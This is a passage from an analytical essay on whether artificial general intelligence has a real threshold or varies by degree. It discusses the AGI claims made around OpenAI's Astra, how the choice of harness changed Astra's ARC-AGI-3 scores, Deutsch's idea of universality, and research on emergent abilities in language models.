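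His alternative is to treat AGI as a relation, so a claim that a system is AGI is complete only when it also specifies the family of tasks, how often each task comes up, how to score performance, and the budget of computing power, time, data and tools. He offers two ways to summarise performance across the tasks, either as the average score or as the highest level that the system reaches on all but a small share of them.

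Suppose a system scores 95 on every written task and 20 on every task that involves photographs. In one office, 90% of the work is written and 10% involves photographs. In another, the work is split evenly between the two.

| Share of written work | Average score | Level reached on at least 90% of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 87.5 | 95 |
| 89% | 86.75 | 20 |
| 50% | 57.5 | 20 |

The system is the same in every row, but it looks highly general in the first office and quite narrow in the second. The middle row illustrates another of Majumdar's results, that arbitrarily small changes in the mix of tasks can remove a system's status as AGI. When the share of written work drops by one percentage point, the score in the last column falls from 95 to 20.

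In this example, though, the 90% rule causes the collapse. The average barely moves, and the system does not change. So the example gives reason to distrust pass-or-fail labels, but no reason to think the underlying capability is fragile.

Majumdar also says that claims of AGI are "undefined" without these specifications, which seems too strong for ordinary purposes. "She speaks fluent French" doesn't specify a set of conversations or a pass mark, but it is plainly true of some people and false of others. If a system did well on every reasonable mix of tasks, at every reasonable budget, we could call it general without specifying a mix or a budget. These details matter when they change whether a system counts as general, as they do for current models.

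Researchers can also choose a reference point openly, as Hendrycks and colleagues do by comparing AI with a well-educated adult. That gives a clear answer to a narrower question. But Goertzel told Musser, "The human level is an arbitrary point", and he and other pioneers of the field always expected machines to go past it.

### What OpenAI and Nvidia claimed

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI, but he left users to decide whether the model met their definition. He ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). TNW's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026), citing the Washington Post, quotes him as saying "I think we're there."

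Brockman was more tentative in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch. He called AGI "this blurry thing" because people have their own definitions of it. He said OpenAI had originally expected AGI to arrive at a moment everyone would recognise, but "it hasn't played out like that at all". He thought the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross most people's threshold.

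Brockman's remark is almost exactly what a supervaluationist would expect someone to say about a borderline case, because different definitions place the first AGI at different models and he did not claim to know which definition was correct. The remark is also much weaker than "we're there", which is the claim that headlines reported when they said AGI had arrived. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* points out that OpenAI made no formal claim of AGI in its launch materials.

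Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was less cautious. He wrote on social media on 7 September that "AGI has arrived" (Revell, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*). His post also mentioned the Nvidia hardware that OpenAI had used to train Astra, according to Kanchwala in *'AGI Has Arrived': Nvidia's Jensen Huang Declares, Credits OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*. He had already made a similar announcement that year. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* notes that he based the first on the popularity of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with some independence. If AGI had already arrived by then, Astra could not have marked its arrival unless the meaning of "AGI" had changed in between.

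OpenAI's own leaders used different criteria for AGI. Brockman stressed Astra's ability to operate a computer. Sam Altman, the chief executive, told customers at a preview that he expected Astra to be the first model that "actually invents new things in a way that matters", which he called "a very AGI-like thing" (Axios, 2026). Altman had recently dismissed AGI as an "irrelevant marketing term", according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026).

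### Two scores from one model

Much of the argument concerned ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of turn-based puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation, whose work builds on Chollet's view of intelligence as efficient learning. The games come without instructions, so a player has to explore, work out the rules, guess the goal and then reach it. Scores depend on both whether the player finishes and how many actions it needs, so trying every possible move does not earn a high score.

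Astra has two headline scores on this benchmark, 62.7% and 99.9%. Both came from the same model, but with different harnesses. A harness is the software that connects a model to a test. It shows the model the current state of the game, passes on the model's moves and determines what the model can remember between moves.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the two set-ups. With the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, the model writes notes and selects which ones to carry forward. With the Provider Adapter harness, the model also keeps its hidden reasoning between requests, and the software compresses long conversations so that the model can keep using its earlier work.

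ARC Prize ran both set-ups at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that affects how much a model works through a problem before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The two headline scores come from different effort settings, but that makes little difference to the comparison. The gap is still about 36 percentage points at maximum effort and about 80 at low effort. Retaining its reasoning helped Astra far more than extra effort did. On the games Astra solved both ways, the Provider Adapter runs were also about 3.7 times faster and used 49% fewer tokens, the small chunks of text that language models process.

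This makes it easy to exaggerate the improvement over earlier models. Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous model, but Sol earned that score with the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% with the same harness, which is still an enormous jump. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains the error and admits that TNW's own launch coverage made it too.

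OpenAI had complained about the Standard harness before Astra came out. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) reported that retaining Sol's reasoning and compressing long conversations had tripled its results. *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3*, from Strands Agents, a toolkit for building AI agents, reports that score for Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model whose official result is 30.16%. This is a vendor's claim about its own product, so it deserves some caution. If it is correct, a change of harness can matter more than the difference between two leading models.

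The right score depends on what we want to know. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare companies fairly, and it believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. The argument for the other harness is that people remember their own thoughts from one move to the next, so it seems odd to compare a model with a person after taking that ability away from the model. Brockman's comments to Stratechery suggest that he would agree, because he regards how a system stores its memories as a detail and thinks what matters is whether it can learn and adapt.

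Comparing Astra with people raises Majumdar's problem again. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public who were not selected for skill at puzzles. Its human baseline for each level was the median number of actions among the players who completed that level. With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than this baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Because the baseline leaves out people who did not finish, it is somewhat more demanding than a typical person's performance. However, Astra could keep written notes, while the participants had no scratch pad.

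### Why ARC Prize did not call it AGI

ARC Prize described Astra as "a noticeable step-function change" in what leading models can do, and said that the model had surpassed human parity on the organization's measure of efficiency. It admitted that it had expected efficiency to remain a dividing line between people and AI. But it wrote that "we are not claiming that it is AGI", and its co-founder Mike Knoop said there was not yet enough evidence to make that claim.

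ARC Prize defines AGI as a system that can learn any skill people can learn, at least as efficiently as they do. The benchmark covers only a small part of that. Its games are self-contained, the same action always has the same effect, and each game has a fixed goal. Running a school or settling a quarrel between neighbours has none of these features. A perfect score is therefore good evidence that a system can learn unfamiliar games of this kind, but fairly weak evidence that it can learn any skill people can.

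Some people will see this as moving the goalposts. Scientific American's 2025 article *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* cites the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter's argument that people redefine real intelligence whenever machines meet the existing definition. Chess once seemed to require thought, but it mattered much less in discussions of intelligence after Deep Blue's victory. When GPT-4.5 passed the Turing test in 2025 by fooling human judges in text conversations, the result received little news coverage.

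The accusation does not fit ARC Prize very well, because the foundation said when it launched the benchmark that a perfect score would not be proof of AGI. There can also be good reasons to replace a test. People cared about chess partly because they thought a machine would need broad intelligence to play it well, and Deep Blue showed that they were wrong. Dropping a test only because a machine had passed it would be much less reasonable.

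Musser observes that AI researchers used to redefine the boundary between people and machines to keep the two apart, whereas the leading laboratories now try to eliminate the distinction.

### Other tests and other critics

The AGI Society, a research association, responded by comparing Astra with the tests that researchers have proposed. Its *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither Huang nor Brockman had specified a definition, a test or a standard of evidence, and that no generally accepted test exists. The proposals it lists include Turing's imitation game, Wozniak's coffee test, a test in which a robot enrols as a student, and one based on doing ordinary jobs. More recently, Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of current AI, and the policy researcher Miles Brundage chose ten very different tasks and would treat success at eight as strong evidence of generality.

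Much of the evidence needed to assess Astra does not exist. For the imitation game, the AGI Society relies on results from earlier GPT models, and it says that nobody has directly tested Astra on some of the other proposed dimensions. It also warns against combining the achievements of separate systems. A few days after Astra's launch, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, an open question about the equations that describe fluid motion. A more capable internal model had produced the argument and Astra had only helped to formalise and check it, so even a correct proof would not be an example of what Astra can discover.

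A similar gap exists under OpenAI's own definition, which concerns economically valuable work. OpenAI has a benchmark for such work, GDPval, but TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* found no GDPval score in the launch materials. OpenAI did report 72.6% on a test of operating a computer, 59.3% on a set of realistic office tasks and 41.4% on automating workflows with several steps. These percentages don't by themselves show whether Astra outperforms people, because that depends on how well people would do on the same tasks.

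Toby Walsh, chief scientist of an AI institute at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age he was confident that there are trivial things an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told the publication that she does not believe Astra is AGI because no definition of AGI is stable enough to judge it by. She also argues that no benchmark score can show that a system has entered "a fundamentally different category of intelligence".

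Johnson is right that the scores cannot show this, but if no definition of AGI is stable enough to settle the question, as her first argument claims, then neither side can conclude whether Astra is AGI. Her second argument assumes that AGI must be a different category. Someone who holds the graded view can agree that Astra has crossed no such boundary, because they do not think there is one.

### Which disagreements are about facts

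"AGI" is ambiguous as well as vague. A vague word like "heap" has one meaning with blurred edges, whereas an ambiguous word like "bank" has separate meanings. Defining each meaning more precisely will not settle an argument between someone who means a riverbank and someone who means a financial institution. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) makes a similar point about AGI, writing that three well-known definitions are three different quantities rather than three estimates of one.

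He illustrates this with the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. On the same evidence, the claim passed under a definition based on task performance but failed under definitions based on a classification of capabilities, on psychological testing and on efficiency at learning new skills. Under an economic definition, the evidence was insufficient to decide. He did all the scoring himself and used evidence from 2024 and 2025, so his verdicts do not carry over to Astra.

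The philosopher David Chalmers has recommended a good way to find out whether people disagree about facts or only about words, which is to forbid the disputed word. If they still disagree when nobody may say "AGI", they disagree about facts, and otherwise their disagreement was only about the word.

Agüera y Arcas says that AGI came with the first large language models because they could do things that nobody had directly trained them to do. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, told Musser that a truly intelligent system would not need to consume the entire internet, and would learn better than people from much less reading. Without the word "AGI", they may have little left to argue about here. Both can accept that language models do a wide range of tasks and need vast amounts of text to learn how, though Agüera y Arcas cares about the range of tasks and Bach about the efficiency of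 learning.

The table applies the same test to the other disputes.

| Question | Mostly about | What would help to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Does Astra outperform people at most economically valuable work? | Facts, after a choice of which work to count | Tests of Astra and skilled people on the same jobs |
| Can an eight-year-old do simple things that Astra cannot? | Facts | Finding such a task, or failing to after a long search |
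| Can Astra invent things that matter? | Facts, after a choice of what matters | A record of its inventions, checked by outside experts |
| Does mastery of language open the way to nearly every other ability? | Facts | Tests of language models on tasks far from their training |
| Is 62.7% or 99.9% the true score? | Words | Stating the harness along with the score |
| Must a general system be able to handle physical objects? | Words | A choice of definition for some purpose |

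Even if Walsh finds a trivial task that a system fails, people can still disagree about whether one failure disqualifies the system from being called AGI. Chilson and Schwitzgebel would call the failure a blind spot, which general systems can have. Walsh appears to require AGI to match all human cognitive abilities, and by that standard a single lasting failure is enough to disqualify a system.

The choice of definition also matters because companies and governments may attach money or legal duties to the term "AGI". Aguilera Briones argues that we should therefore ask who wrote a definition and who gains when a system meets it. He says a company that profits from announcing AGI may still be telling the truth, but its definition is less suitable as a public standard. This applies to Huang, whose company sells the chips, and to OpenAI, which sells the model.

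The most important dispute for the near future may be about learning. Stratechery's interviewer suggested that AGI might require a model that keeps learning after training. Brockman replied that a system that writes notes for itself had already gone much further than people expected. Part of this dispute is factual and doesn't depend on the word "AGI". If a company gives Astra a new job and a way to keep notes, will it be as good at the job after six months as a person who started on the same day? If so, the remaining disagreement will mostly be about whether to call note-taking "learning". If not, Astra will lack an ability that employers expect of every new recruit, whatever its score on ARC-AGI-3.

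## The case for a real threshold

People who hold the binary view believe that general intelligence has a threshold, and the heap argument does not rule one out. Their best example comes from the theory of computation, where a small addition to a very simple machine lets it compute anything that any computer can.

### From one counter to two

Imagine a machine with a fixed list of instructions and one counter, which can hold a whole number of any size. It can add one to the counter, subtract one, or check whether the counter is at zero, and the result of the check determines which instruction comes next.

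This machine can check whether the brackets in a formula balance. It adds one to its counter for each opening bracket and subtracts one for each closing bracket, and the brackets balance if the count never goes below zero and ends at zero. It cannot do this for formulas that mix round and square brackets. The machine would need to track the order in which the brackets opened, because "([])" is correct and "([)]" is not, but the counter records only how many are open. A longer list of instructions can handle brackets nested ten deep, but any such list will fail on some deeper formula.

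A second counter removes the limit. In 1961 Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, proved that two counters are enough for any computation, as long as the input is in a suitable code. The machine encodes several numbers as one. To store 3 and 1, for example, it holds 2³ × 3¹ = 24 in the first counter. To change the 3 to a 4, it doubles the 24 by repeatedly subtracting one from the first counter and adding two to the second until the first reaches zero. The second then holds 48, which is 2⁴ × 3¹. Using more primes lets the machine store more numbers, and a few numbers can represent everything in a computer's memory.

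A counter machine crosses a real threshold when it gets a second counter. Some simple tasks are impossible with one counter, but two are enough to compute everything computable. Adding more only makes the machine faster.

But crossing the threshold does not make the machine useful. To represent the number 100 in this code, it has to store 2¹⁰⁰, and to change the 100 to 101 it has to count down from 2¹⁰⁰ to zero. At a billion subtractions a second, that would take about 40 trillion years. A pocket calculator, which is not universal, does the same addition immediately.

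The threshold for universal computation is also very low. In a system called Rule 110, each cell in a row is black or white, and its next colour depends only on its present colour and those of its two neighbours. The mathematician Matthew Cook proved that even this system is universal. General-purpose computers have been universal since the 1940s, so universal computation cannot be what today's AI lacks. The binary view therefore needs a higher threshold that concerns thinking.

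No real computer or brain is strictly universal, because each has finite memory. A good reply is to consider what happens when we add more. A larger counter doesn't help the one-counter machine with mixed brackets, but an ordinary computer with more memory can run larger programs without any change to its design. Finite memory still matters in practice, though. If nobody ever writes a formula with brackets nested more than ten deep, a one-counter machine with enough instructions will do as well as a universal one.

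### Deutsch's universal explainers

The best-known defender of a threshold for thinking is David Deutsch, the Oxford physicist who founded quantum computation. In his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity*, he describes a "jump to universality", in which people gradually improve a system for some limited purpose until it suddenly can do everything in a class. Writing is one of his examples. A script with one sign per word needs a new sign for every new word. Scribes may add a few signs for sounds just to spell foreign names, but once they have a sign for every sound, they can write any word in the language, including words nobody has invented yet.

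Deutsch thinks that human minds made a similar jump and that people are now universal explainers, able to understand anything that can be explained. He expects AGI to arrive by the same kind of jump. His argument that no other mind could understand more than we can goes roughly as follows:

1. A brain is a universal computer, so it can run any program that another mind could run, limited only by speed and memory.
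2. Technology can supply more speed and memory.
3. If people still could not understand something that another mind could, the obstacle would have to be something other than hardware.
4. We have no good reason to believe in such an obstacle. Believing in one means accepting that part of the world is inexplicable, which Deutsch considers no better than appealing to the supernatural.

Deutsch, in *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019), concludes that an AGI could never be as far above humans as humans are above insects.

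One problem is that running a program is different from understanding it. A patient clerk could do every calculation in a weather forecast by hand without learning why storms form. Deutsch can reply that understanding is itself a program, so a brain can run that too. But he also thinks an ape's brain could run a human mind if somebody rewired it neuron by neuron. Apes as they are cannot learn quantum theory, so even if a brain could run a program, its owner might never be able to understand what the program does.

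The argument therefore depends mostly on the fourth step. The astronomer Martin Rees has suggested that parts of reality may be beyond us, as quantum theory is beyond chimpanzees. Those parts would not be supernatural, because some other mind might be able to explain them. Deutsch replies that anyone who calls something impossible should explain why. That is fair, but the claim that people can understand everything also needs support. The best support is that science has explained things from atoms to distant galaxies without meeting a clear limit. This is good evidence that people can understand a great deal, but weak evidence that they can understand everything, because they may be unable to notice ideas they cannot think.

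People also differ greatly in what they can explain. In *David Deutsch*, an interview for his podcast, Patel pointed out that more than a fifth of American adults were at the lowest level of a national literacy survey, where people may be unable to add up a bank deposit slip. He asked whether they too could have created the theory of quantum computing. Deutsch said yes, except for people with brain damage. He attributed the differences to "software", meaning people's existing ideas, culture and interests. He gave the example of some of his relatives who, when forced to emigrate, quickly learned languages they had never wanted to speak.

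Patel then cited identical twins raised apart, whose IQ scores correlate at about 0.8. Deutsch answered that some unmeasured influence, such as how adults treat a child at a certain age, might explain the correlation. He doesn't really need this answer, because inherited differences in speed or memory are compatible with universality. A computer can be a hundred times slower than another and still run all the same programs.

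A more serious difficulty is that the same defence applies to machines. If someone's failure to learn quantum theory does not count against their universality, because different ideas or interests might have changed the result, then a language model's failure at some task does not show that it lacks universality either. Deutsch needs a separate reason to think that language models fall below the threshold.

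### Why Deutsch thinks better imitation is not progress

Deutsch's reason is that AI programs work in the opposite way to thinking. In his 2019 essay, he writes that every improvement in chess programs since Alan Turing's first design in 1948 came from confining the program's attention more narrowly to moves likely to win. An AGI could learn to win at chess, but it could also refuse to play, choose the most interesting move instead of the best one, or invent a new game. So adding more built-in functions to a program will never make it general. Deutsch and Siskin write in *Knowledge Creation and its Risks* that "Progress in AI is not progress in AGI."

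Deutsch applies the same reasoning to chatbots. He sees no reason to believe that a program gets closer to being a person when it goes from fooling a judge for five minutes to fooling one for an hour, because universality, unlike imitation, does not come in degrees. Similarly, an actor may play a surgeon more convincingly with every performance without getting any closer to being able to remove an appendix.

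This is a good argument against tests that reward only a convincing appearance, but it is weaker when success depends on something other than a judge's impression. A program that imitates a mathematician well enough to produce correct new proofs is doing mathematics, just as an actor who reliably removed appendixes would be doing surgery.

The chess example also fits language models poorly. Their developers made them more capable largely by training them on more text about more subjects, which widened their range. Deutsch can answer that developers still choose the training objective, so the model has no goals of its own. But a system could have a very wide range of abilities without choosing any goals.

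Deutsch's recent statements suggest that this choice matters most to him. At a public event on 24 September 2025, Sam Altman told him that language models might solve quantum gravity, one of the great open problems in physics, within a few years, according to SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI*. Altman suggested this as a test of AGI for a future GPT-8. Deutsch thinks we cannot test for AGI as we test software, according to The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*. He says we know from people's stories that they are general intelligences, because human thinking is "primarily about choosing motivations".

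He also told The Spectator Australia that AGI is nowhere near and that existing language models "are not the way to achieve it". He has continued this criticism in 2026. The University of Oxford's *Technology, Computation and Superintelligence* series lists a discussion with him on 30 July called "Limitations of the LLM Paradigm in Artificial Intelligence".

By this standard, even a correct solution to the Navier–Stokes problem would not make OpenAI's internal model an AGI if people had chosen the problem for it. A system could therefore do nearly all human intellectual work without being an AGI in Deutsch's sense, which means a person. In his book he assumes that the ability to explain, consciousness and the other attributes of a person come together, because they seem to have arrived together in humans. He calls this assumption tentative, and it rests on a single case, so it may not hold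 for AI.

Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind proposes a narrower limit in "LLMs can't jump". According to The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might*, he accepts that language models can draw logical conclusions, generalise from data and pick the best of several known explanations, as a doctor does with symptoms. He argues that they cannot invent a cause that nobody has yet put into words. Einstein did this when he rethought space and time, although Newton's physics fitted nearly all the data. The one known anomaly, a small shift in Mercury's orbit, had led astronomers to suggest an unseen planet, and Zahavy thinks a system that learns by correcting its errors would have done the same. But few people ever make a leap like Einstein's, so a model's failure to make one would not distinguish it from most of the people Deutsch counts as universal.

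### A planner that can use any model of the world

Another argument for the binary view is popular with some AI safety researchers who expect AGI to be very hard to control. It tries to identify the mechanism that makes a mind general:

1. Some capabilities are all-or-nothing, like universal computation, and some have only one correct form, like the rules of probability.
2. Human thought is universal, because people can form a mental model of anything that mathematics can describe.
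3. Any agent in a world too large to fit inside its mind needs this ability, because it cannot know in advance what it will have to understand.
4. General intelligence is an algorithm that takes any such model, together with a goal, and works out a plan.
5. The algorithm depends on universal modelling, which a system either has or lacks. A system therefore either has general intelligence or lacks it.

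The comparison with probability in the first premise does not support a threshold. Someone who puts the chance of rain at 51% and the chance of no rain at 50% should be willing to pay £1.01 for a pair of tickets, one of which pays £1 if it rains and the other £1 if it doesn't, and they will certainly lose a penny. If their two percentages added up to 150%, they would lose 50 pence. The loss grows gradually as they depart from the one correct way to reason. Universal computation does have a threshold, but this means only that some capabilities are all-or-nothing, and general intelligence may not be one of them.

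The case for the second premise rests on abstraction. A chess player thinks of a long series of moves as a strategy, and an economist thinks of millions of traders as a market. Markets have their own rules, which people can learn and use in further theories. Critics reply that people can reliably follow only some tens of steps of deliberate reasoning. If an idea had too many parts to hold in mind and could not be simplified, nobody could grasp it, even though the only obstacle would be memory. Pencil and paper would help someone check each part, but perhaps not understand the whole.

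Animals are a problem for the third premise. Bees find flowers and cats catch mice in a world far larger than their brains. Defenders can say that animals cope only with the kinds of situations evolution prepared them for, whereas a general agent has to cope with anything. But this reply makes the premise true almost by definition, and it leaves open whether a system with a wide but limited range could do all the work that people care about.

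One objection to the last two premises is that a result can still come in degrees when one of its ingredients is all-or-nothing. For example, playing the piano requires a piano, which you either have or don't, but people play at every level from beginner to concert pianist. Programmers have also combined universal computers with planning algorithms for decades. AIXI considers every computable model of its world, but practical approximations to it have not produced the leap in results that this argument might lead us to expect.

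Defenders reply that those systems cannot efficiently plan with new ideas of their own. A person who hears the rules of an unfamiliar card game can work out, before playing a hand, that it is wise to save the high cards. Defenders say an animal can learn whether a new fruit is good only by eating it. Planning with new ideas seems to be an important ability, but it also seems to vary by degrees, since some people who have just heard the rules can plan one move ahead and others can plan five.

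Defenders also have an explanation for why language models seem so general. If you tell a model that "blorf" means 7 and ask for blorf plus 2, it will answer 9, although it has probably never seen the word. It has learned a template with a blank for the name. Defenders suggest that models also have templates for larger tasks, up to "solve an equation" or "write like this author", and can fill in and combine these templates but not create new ones.

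A large enough stock of templates might be all that a system needs, which is a problem for this explanation. A model that has mastered a hundred board games may manage the next one, and there may be only so many different kinds of problem. Defenders of a threshold accept this in principle but expect this route to generality to be too inefficient to be practical, so their dispute with the graded view is partly about efficiency. Similarly, a one-counter machine can handle any brackets that people actually write if its list of instructions is long enough.

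### How smooth growth can have a limit point

Some critics accept that universality is all-or-nothing but expect the abilities behind it to grow smoothly. A system's methods might gradually become more general until they covered a whole class of problems, with no abrupt change when they reached that point.

A geometric series shows how a cause that varies smoothly can have a threshold. Suppose that an idea has value *a* and leads on average to *r* further ideas of the same value, each of which leads to *r* more, and so on. The total value is a + ar + ar² + …, which equals a/(1 − r) when *r* is below 1. The table shows the totals when *a* is 1.

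| *r* | First 100 terms | First 1,000 terms | All terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 63 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 100 | 1,000 | No limit |
| 1.01 | 170 | About 2.1 million | No limit |

The final total is 2*a* when *r* is 0.5, 10*a* when *r* is 0.9, and infinite when *r* reaches 1. The binary view is therefore right that there is a real threshold at 1. But the total also grows before that point, so a system just below the threshold would already be far more productive than one at 0.5. This account describes language models better than one in which they have no general intelligence at all.

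The threshold is also hard to see over short periods. Over the first 100 terms, the totals for *r* = 0.99, 1 and 1.01 are 63, 100 and 170, with no sudden jump. The difference becomes enormous only over a much longer run. If later ideas are worth less because people find the easy ones first, the total may stay finite even when *r* is 1.

Defenders of the binary view think that a mind that builds on its own ideas would start a feedback loop of this kind. Critics point out that similar loops already exist, since AI helps researchers build better AI. A new loop would add to these, but it is not obvious why it would be much more powerful.

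### The same dispute about humans and animals

Biologists and psychologists have had a similar argument about human minds. Charles Darwin wrote in *The Descent of Man* (1871) that the mental difference between people and the higher animals "certainly is one of degree and not of kind". The psychologists Derek Penn, Keith Holyoak and Daniel Povinelli disagreed in *Darwin's mistake* (2008). They accept that our bodies and brains evolved continuously from those of other animals but argue that our minds are discontinuous with theirs.

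Penn and his colleagues argue that many animals can notice that two things look alike, but only people can reason about relations between relations. In one common test, an animal sees two identical shapes and must choose between two pairs of new shapes, one identical and one mismatched. Baboons have passed versions with many shapes in each display, but they did worse with fewer shapes. Penn and his colleagues think the baboons were responding to how varied the display looked. People use these abstract relations to think about things nobody can see, such as gravity or another person's beliefs.

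Later experiments narrowed the gap. In 2015 Anna Smirnova and colleagues reported that two hooded crows trained only to match identical items passed the test with just two shapes on each card. This is still far from explaining the tides by gravity, but if crows have some of this ability, the difference looks more like one of degree.

Extinction also makes the gap look wider than it was. The last common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees lived millions of years ago, and every species between it and us has died out. Each of our ancestors presumably thought much as its parents did. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel has found that the human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly what we would expect in a primate brain of its size. Evolution may therefore have enlarged an existing design rather than adding a new one. A threshold is still possible, because a gradual increase can produce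 a sudden change, as when heated water starts to boil.

Deutsch agrees with Penn and colleagues that the difference is one of kind. Patel asked him about a cat that opens a door by jumping from a worktop onto the handle, though it has never seen another cat do it. Deutsch replied that genes can supply very sophisticated programs for dealing with new surroundings. A wolf chasing a rabbit has never seen that exact pattern of trees, but another wolf with the same program would do the same thing in the same place. He contrasted this with telling a story around a campfire, which needs less sophisticated programming but requires creativity.

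Chimpanzee behaviour is harder to explain in this way. In 1999 Andrew Whiten and colleagues listed 39 behaviours, including ways of using tools, that were customary in some chimpanzee communities and absent from others, where the surroundings did not obviously explain the absence. This suggests that some chimpanzees discovered techniques and others learned from them, although it does not show that they understood why the techniques worked.

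The geometric series suggests how both sides could be partly right. Suppose each generation discovers one unit of know-how and passes on a fixed share of everything it knows. If half survives, the total levels off at 2 units. If 90% survives, it levels off at 10, and if nothing is ever lost, it grows without limit. In a 2012 computer model, Hannah Lewis and Kevin Laland found that more faithful copying greatly increases how much culture builds up. A difference of degree in teaching and copying could therefore separate a species with a few tricks from one with physics. Much of what makes humans general would then belong to their culture, and language models learn from the written record of that culture.

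Holyoak's later work makes it harder to use the gap between humans and animals as evidence about AI, because reasoning about relations may separate people from most animals without clearly separating them from language models. In 2023 he, Taylor Webb and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 matched or beat people on many analogy problems without special training. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell then found that GPT models did much worse than people on letter puzzles with a shuffled alphabet. Webb, Holyoak and Lu replied that those puzzles require counting, which language models are bad at, and that GPT-4 could solve them when allowed to write and run code.

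### What each side predicts

The two views lead to different expectations about AI systems:

| What to look at | If there is a real threshold | If general capability only varies by degrees |
|---|---|---|
| Systems that fall just short | They fail at some kinds of problem however much time and memory they get | They have partial success at nearly every kind of problem |
| Unfamiliar games as complex as chess | Systems below the threshold learn them less well than an average beginner | Performance falls gradually as games become less familiar |
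| Independence from developers | Systems start to build new abilities without further training | Systems need steadily less help |
| Internal workings | Researchers find a distinct mechanism for general planning | Researchers find many methods, some broader than others |

Astra's success on ARC-AGI-3 is some evidence against the view that leading models cannot learn new kinds of problem. It doesn't refute the prediction about games, because the benchmark's games are much simpler than chess. Defenders of the view could reply that the benchmark's games resemble something in Astra's training data. This reply is hard to check because nobody has a good way to measure how different a new game is from everything in a model's training data.

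Crossing a threshold might also have no visible effect for a long time. Deutsch believes that early humans had the mental potential of modern people but lived for hundreds of thousands of years in cultures that suppressed new ideas. Similarly, a general planning mechanism in an AI might at first be so weak that the system still relied almost entirely on its older methods. If so, slow and steady progress would not refute the binary view, but the view would be of little help in predicting when capabilities will rise. Sudden gains would not confirm it, since a model can suddenly become good at one task without becoming universal.

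A more demanding test would be to train a model only on text written before a certain date and ask it to make discoveries that came later, but nobody knows how long the gap between the two should be. If it were a few years, the model might succeed by combining known ideas from two fields when no single scientist had studied both. If it were eighty years, failure would prove little because nearly everyone would fail too.

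Another option is to remove everything about one scientific field from the training data and give the model the problems that led people to create it. A model that reinvented the field would have produced new ideas by almost anyone's standard, though Deutsch could still object that people had chosen the problems.

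## Whether measured progress has been smooth or sudden

Most of the evidence on thresholds comes from the scores of successive AI systems on the same tests. Some scores have stayed near zero for years and then risen sharply, while others have risen steadily. The same systems have often produced both patterns, which suggests that the pattern depends partly on how people measure progress.

### Emergent abilities

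The best-known evidence for sudden change comes from *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), in which Wei, Tay and colleagues collected cases from earlier studies. They call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. On a graph of score against model size, the score stays near chance up to a certain size and then rises well above chance. They compare this to a phase transition, like water turning to steam.

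For example, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on three-digit addition and subtraction until they reached 13 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Addition with four or five digits required 175 billion. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, models from three families with around 10 billion parameters did no better than guessing, while those with 70 to 280 billion did clearly better.

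Wei and colleagues argue that nobody could have predicted these abilities by extrapolating from smaller models. Their example is a test in which a model must judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 failed it even at full size, and its developers suggested that the model's basic design might be the reason. Google's PaLM later passed with a similar design and 540 billion parameters.

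The thresholds were not fixed, however. Wei and colleagues note that a model trained on better data might acquire the same ability at a smaller size. Counter machines, by contrast, have a fixed threshold of two counters.

### How a scoring rule can produce a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that many of these jumps come from the scoring rule. If a task has ten independent steps, each step succeeds with probability *p*, and a single mistake ruins the result, then the whole task succeeds with probability *p*¹⁰.

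| Chance of success on each step | Average number of steps right | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.80 | 8 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 9 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 9.5 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 9.9 | 90% |

Suppose a task has ten independent steps and a model must get all of them right. If its accuracy on each step improves from 0.80 to 0.99, it gets about two more steps right per task, but it goes from finishing one task in nine to finishing nine in ten. At 0.50, it gets half the steps right and almost never finishes. It would usually score zero on a test of 100 such tasks, so the ability would seem to be absent.

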